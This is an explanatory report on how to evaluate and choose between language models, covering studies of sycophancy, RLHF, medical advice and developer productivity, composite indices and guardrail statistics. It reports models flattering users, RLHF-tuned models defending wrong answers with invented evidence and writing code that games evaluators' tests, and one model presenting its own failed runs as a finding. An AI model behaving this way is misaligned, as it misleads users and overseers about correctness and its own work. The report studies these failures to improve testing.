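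By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and introduce a trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour even when an A/B test looked good.

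When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so many users objected that OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protest showed that many people preferred GPT-4o, but it didn't show that they were better off using it.

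### Flattery and warmth

Experiments confirm that people can prefer advice that makes them behave worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

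On seven-point scales, people in the third experiment rated the sycophantic chatbot about 0.5 points higher for quality and were 0.6 points more willing to use it again. They also felt 1.0 point more in the right and were 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. A company that compared the two chatbots by quality ratings or by users' willingness to return would have chosen the sycophantic one.

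Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who were unwilling to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined disputes avoid that problem, and willingness to make amends fell more in those, by 1.0 to 1.5 points. However, all three experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. The main results are also about people's intentions soon after reading the advice, and they may not have acted on them.

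A friendlier tone can also make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models on the result and compared each with its original version. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four tests.)

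The warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K (a set of mathematics problems), except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A team that had changed only its model's personality, and reran only these tests, would probably have concluded that it had done no damage.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same answers. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain why the warm models made more errors. The study shows that making a model warmer can make it less accurate, but it didn't measure whether users preferred the warm models. Commercial developers may also have better ways to make a model friendly than the simple fine-tuning in this experiment.

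Making the tone cooler would probably not undo the harm from flattery. Cheng and colleagues varied how warm and human the replies sounded and found no significant difference in how strongly people felt they were in the right. That feeling depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour. A test for sycophancy should therefore include users who state a false belief or describe something they did wrong, and measure how often the model agrees with them.

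### Wrong answers that convince people

Preference tuning can also make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. For the reading task they tried two training signals, one based on general votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar answers. They then asked 45 people to judge whether the models' answers were correct, allowing 3 minutes for a reading answer and 10 for a program. The table shows the changes after tuning, in percentage points. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases.

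| Task and training signal | Answers people approved | People's mistaken verdicts | Wrong answers people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general votes | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

The last column is a share of the wrong answers, not of all answers. On the programming task, approvals and mistaken verdicts rose by almost the same amount while correctness hardly changed, so nearly all the extra approvals must have been for wrong programs. Some of the tuned model's programs failed the full set of tests but passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading task, the models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

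The programming experiment made this outcome fairly likely because its training signal rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose that signal because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own. The reading experiment with Chatbot Arena votes is closer to ordinary practice and had a similar result. These models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now obsolete, and evaluators with more time would have caught more errors. The experiment shows that tuning can widen the gap between approval and correctness, but its percentages can't be used to estimate the effect in current models. A team can check for the same effect by having someone with reference answers and no time limit review a sample of approved answers.

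### Medical decisions by members of the public

A model can also answer test questions well and still not help people, because they have to describe the problem and act on the reply. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. Each person had to name a possible condition and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use.

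When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but did not include it in their final answer.

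The models alone therefore scored more than 60 points higher at naming a condition than people did when using them. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions when a user leaves something out. A higher score on medical exam questions would not show this, because those questions already contain the relevant facts. Bean and colleagues also found that neither a standard medical benchmark nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how people would fare. Tests of a product that gives medical advice therefore need to include real members of the public.

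### Programmers' estimates and their working time

People can misjudge how much a tool helps them, even in work they know well. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by about 20%. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been small, but the developers' estimate was still far off.

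METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, but METR thinks AI probably did speed up the work, and by more than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

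The developers' expectations did contain useful information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the second trial, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. A team could use such forecasts to decide where to look for a benefit, then measure the work to see how large the benefit is.

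Saving time on a task is also different from producing more value. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One reason could be that people use AI for jobs that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as building an interactive display of their data. Even the lower estimates may be too high. Seven respondents estimated at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

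### Outcomes to measure

A team should choose outcomes that do not depend on users' approval. The table gives examples for a coding assistant, each paired with an easier measure that could mislead.

| Outcome | What to record | Easier measure that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of assigned tasks that pass tests the model has not seen | Suggestions accepted |
| Errors noticed later | Faults traced to the new code within a month | Thumbs-up on the day |
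| Corrections | How much of the code people rewrite | Number of messages |
| Time spent | Time until the work is acceptable, including checking and repairs | Users' estimates of time saved |
| Effects after weeks | Success and continued use, compared for similar tasks | Return visits in the first few days |

Other products need their own tests. A service that gives personal advice could ask people a month later what they did and whether they regret it. Their answers would still be self-reports, but by then they would know more about the consequences than when they first rated the advice. For medical advice, a clinician who doesn't know which model each person used could review the decisions they made.

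The team should assign users to groups at random and compare the full groups, including users who gave up. In METR's second trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Leaving out unfinished tasks would make the remaining times hard to compare. The team should also record active working time, because several developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

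A/B tests of outcomes need many users. If 70% of tasks succeed with the old model, detecting a fall of 2 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 8,200 users per version, with one task each. Ten tasks from each of 820 users would be weaker evidence, because tasks from the same user are not independent. A company with fewer users can run a smaller, closely supervised trial, but it would detect only larger differences.

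Before relying on an A/B test, the team should run the same model in both groups, as Kohavi and colleagues recommend. About one in 20 of these comparisons should show a significant difference at the usual 5% level, and a much higher rate would suggest a fault in the testing system. The real test should then run for at least several weeks, since even the decline in search visits took almost two weeks to become clear. If the team has to release the new model sooner, it can leave a small random group on the old one and keep comparing the two to detect errors that take a month to surface.

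## Deciding when the measures disagree

Careful tests of two models often find that each is better on some measures. For example, judges may prefer Model B to Model A, and B may refuse fewer harmless requests but make more errors and take longer to finish. A team can combine these results into one weighted score. It can also rule out any model that another beats on every measure, then choose among the rest by judgement. A third method, usually the best for deciding on a release, is to pick one measure to improve and limit how much the others may worsen.

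### The case for a single score

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as Ren and colleagues found when they compared knowledge and reasoning tests. Separate scores therefore measure much the same thing, and combining them averages out some of the noise in each. A combined score also lets readers compare models tested on different benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research organization that publishes it, borrowed the method from educational testing, where students may have sat different exams. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* documentation gives the predicted score as

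$$\text{predicted score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model rated 164 should score 60% and one rated 166 should score 65%. Epoch AI estimates the difficulties from models' overlapping results rather than setting them by hand.

Such an index is useful for shortlisting models, but Epoch AI warns that a specialized model can have a low rating and still be excellent in its field. The choice of benchmarks can also reverse a close comparison. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra an overall rating of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a rating of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra has 164 and Fable 167. Gaps this small may be within the margin of error, especially since a rating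 for one field can rest on as few as two benchmarks. Ratings also shift as Epoch AI adds results. Fable 5.1 had 166 by 23 October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

A combined score can hide a very large drop in one area. The testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted those refusals as failures instead, Fable's overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

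### Averages that change their winner

Many composite scores are simple weighted averages, and their rankings can depend on choices that have nothing to do with the models. In an invented example, Model P answers 80% of questions correctly and takes 6 seconds, while Model Q answers 70% correctly and takes 4 seconds. To put both measures on one scale, an evaluator gives the best model on each measure 1 and the worst 0, then gives accuracy 60% of the weight and speed 40%. P wins, but any one of three small changes makes Q the winner:

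| Method | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Accuracy gets 40% of the weight and speed 60% | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Each result is a fraction of the best one | 0.867 | 0.925 |
| Model R joins the comparison | 0.600 | 0.850 |

Model R answers 40% of questions correctly and takes 6 seconds, so nobody would choose it. But including R in the comparison raises Q's accuracy score from 0 to 0.75, because R is now the worst model on accuracy and Q's 70% is three quarters of the way from R's 40% to the best result.

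Comparing the measures in their own units solves this problem. P is 10 points more accurate and 2 seconds slower, so it is the better choice if a second of waiting matters less than 5 points of accuracy. Adding R doesn't affect that comparison.

How much of one measure to give up for another depends on the user, so some researchers let users set the weights. Jung and colleagues built an interface where people choose how much each kind of prompt should count and watch the ranking change. Dynaboard, an earlier system they cite, does this for measures such as accuracy and efficiency. But with any fixed weights, a large enough gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another. A model could offset a rise in harmful answers by being faster, which few teams would knowingly accept.

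### Equal on an index, unequal at work

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. They count 65% as a failure, because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low token limit that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

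Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's index in November. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Astra averaged 65% on the real work and Fable averaged 17 points more. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. A firm with similar work would have had good reason to prefer Fable, but could not have learned this from the index.

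The test is small, and other workplaces might get a different result. The October round had only 11 tasks, so one task can move the average by at most 9 points, and a 17-point gap must come from at least two tasks. Averages from different months are also hard to compare, because Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a task on making basic charts after Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. Astra's unchanged 65% is therefore weak evidence that the newer version is no better at this work.

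Other composite scores rank the same two models differently. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' index at its maximum reasoning setting and tied with Astra at a lower one. Astra came first on GDPx, which has 206 tasks from 11 fields where its creators expect the strongest models to be most valuable. However, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls Astra bad at software engineering.

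One of the 11 fields is alignment, where Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 9.3%, largely because Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. If all the fields count equally, alignment adds 2.6 points to Astra's lead. Yet Mowshowitz considers Astra "pretty misaligned" in ordinary use. A buyer should read the scores for the fields relevant to their use and check what those tasks involve.

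### Models that no other model beats

One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so choosing between them doesn't require weights. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations, but if they are right, Astra dominates Sol on these two measures. Charts of score against price use the same idea when they mark the models whose scores no cheaper model matches.

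Discarding dominated models is a safe first step, because no sensible set of weights would rank one of them first, but it rarely settles a choice between two models. If seven measures were independent and each was equally likely to favour either model, one model would win on all seven only 1.6% of the time. Real measures are correlated, which makes that outcome more likely, but models A and B each win on some measures.

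A company can also use more than one model. Moondra and colleagues recommend a small portfolio of models, and found six that together covered twice as many Arena votes as the top six in the global ranking. The company would then have to test and maintain every model and send each request to the right one.

### One goal with limits on the rest

Companies that run A/B tests commonly choose one measure that a new version must improve and several guardrail measures, each with its own limit. Under this rule, unlike with a weighted score, a higher win rate cannot make up for a rise in harmful answers beyond the limit.

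The team should set each limit according to what it would allow in practice. If a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a month, a limit that lets harmful compliance rise by 0.5 percentage points allows 500 more harmful answers a month. If the team would not accept that many, the limit is too loose. The team should write the limits down before it sees any results, because it is easy to find reasons to loosen a limit slightly when an otherwise attractive model has narrowly missed it.

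Guardrails can still fail when small losses, each within the limit, add up over several releases. Six increases of 0.5 points would raise harmful compliance from 1% to 4%, even though every release passed. A team can prevent this by also setting a fixed ceiling, such as 1.5%. Any limit is somewhat arbitrary at the edge, since a loss of 0.49 points is hardly better than one of 0.51.

### Non-inferiority tests

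A team can check a limit with a non-inferiority trial, which medical researchers use to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the standard one. The team first sets the largest acceptable loss, *δ*, then calculates a confidence interval for the true loss and accepts the model only if the whole interval lies below *δ*. With a 90% interval, a model whose true loss is exactly *δ* has a 5% chance of passing.

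If both models have a true failure rate of *p*, the number of trials per model that gives the new one an 80% chance of passing is about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

For a harmful compliance rate near 1% and a limit of 0.5 points, *n* is about 4,900. A limit of 0.1 points would take 25 times as many requests, and a limit of zero cannot be tested this way. Giving both models the same requests can reduce the number needed. If half of each model's failures are on requests the other also fails, about 2,500 requests are enough for the 0.5-point limit.

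Many teams instead run a small test and report "no significant difference". Suppose they send 200 harmful requests to each model, and A answers two and B five, the same rates as in the larger invented test (1% and 2.5%). The 95% interval for the increase runs from −1.1 to 4.1 points, so the difference is not significant, but B could still be giving four more harmful answers per 100 requests. If those were the true rates, a test of this size would miss the difference roughly four times in five. A team that wanted to release B would have a reason to test as little as possible, whereas a small sample makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass.

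Several guardrails together can also block a good model. If a candidate is exactly as good as the old model and has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 33% chance of passing them all. For an 80% chance overall, it needs about a 96% chance of passing each, which raises the number of harmful requests the team must test from 4,900 to about 8,900. The team doesn't need the correction for multiple testing that it would use when searching many slices, because a model has to pass every test.

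Better statistical methods can sometimes narrow the intervals without adding questions. In a report for the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use a regression that estimates both each question's difficulty and each model's ability. NIST tested it on 22 models and three benchmarks, and says that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

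### Official guidance and developers' release criteria

Official guidance covers how to run tests more fully than how large a loss to accept. A best-practice document published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes interpreting results and trying to break a model's safeguards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The draft's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes.

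A second NIST draft, from August, describes a four-stage method for organizations to build tests around their own objectives, instead of using what ANSI (2026), the US standards federation, calls "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST (2026) invited comments from business decision-makers and procurement specialists as well as technical staff. Tailored tests are sensible because a hospital and a games company should not use the same limits, but each organization then has to set and defend its own limits.

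Developers state some release criteria. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would block a release over deception or unreliable behaviour. But without a numerical limit, a developer can decide after the test whether a decline is large enough to matter.

Launch announcements usually give gains in more detail than losses. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI selected the main charts for GPT-6.2 to make its models look good, though readers can click through to the other results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with", but that doesn't tell a buyer how much worse they are, or at what. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent developers' reports and found that none included calibration. A buyer should therefore not assume that there were no losses because none were reported.

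### The decision on Models A and B

The table brings together the invented results from the earlier tests and adds invented limits, which the team set in advance.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Requirement for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of B against A | – | 56% | Whole interval above 50% | Pass |
| Accuracy | 50% | 56% | At most 2 points lower | Pass |
| Error rate | 20% | 36% | At most 2 points higher | Fail |
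| Calibration error | 2.9 points | 28.9 points | At most 5 points higher | Fail |
| Answers finished within 10 seconds | 95% | 70% | At most 3 points lower | Fail |
| Harmful requests answered | 1.0% | 2.5% | At most 0.5 points higher | Fail |
| Harmless lookalikes refused | 8% | 3% | At most 2 points higher | Pass |

B should not replace A. It meets the goal of a higher win rate but breaks four limits, and doubling every limit would not change any of the results. The closest failure is on harmful compliance, where the 90% interval for the increase, 0.54 to 2.46 points, is entirely above the limit.

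Counting wins would be much less reliable. A leads on four measures and B on three. Adding the hallucination rate and the median waiting time would make it six to three, even though both largely repeat information already in the table.

The safety test was also too small for its limit. With 1,000 requests per model, even a candidate that answered the same number of harmful requests as A would have failed, because the interval would have reached 0.73 points. The next candidate needs the larger test, or it may fail no matter how safe it is.

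### Remedies for Model B

B's overconfidence is the easiest fault to fix. If the earlier result held on new questions, temperature scaling would reduce B's calibration error to 4.1 points, which is within the limit, but it would not correct any answers.

The team could reduce B's errors by making it abstain more often. If B withheld the answers it gave at 80% confidence, it would answer 408 of the original 1,000 questions correctly and 192 incorrectly. Its error rate would fall to 19.2%, slightly below A's, but its accuracy would fall to 40.8%, 9 points below A's. B would then be the better choice only if a wrong answer did at least 11.5 times as much harm as a right one did good. Its win rate would probably fall too, since judges rarely prefer an answer that doesn't help.

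Shorter answers would reduce the wait, but if length explains as much of B's lead as in the earlier example, B's win rate would fall to about 51.7%. Shortening the answers is still worth trying first, because adding an instruction to be brief takes almost no effort and a quick test would show whether B keeps its lead.

A limited release of B could make sense where wrong answers do little damage and harmful requests are rare, such as in an internal tool that suggests product names. General conversation is a less suitable place to start, even though B won 60% of those comparisons, because the public can send harmful requests there. Medical questions should stay with A. If the company sorts requests automatically, it also has to test the sorting, because a program that misdirects 5% of 100,000 medical questions would send 5,000 of them to B.

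Retraining takes the most work, but it is the only one of these remedies that could reduce errors and harmful compliance without giving up most of what B gained. The team could add factuality to the preference data, as FLAME and F-DPO do. It could also reward confidence that matches accuracy, and train on harmful requests together with harmless ones that resemble them. It would then have to repeat every test, including those B passed, with new prompts. A should stay in service until a retrained version of B passes them all.
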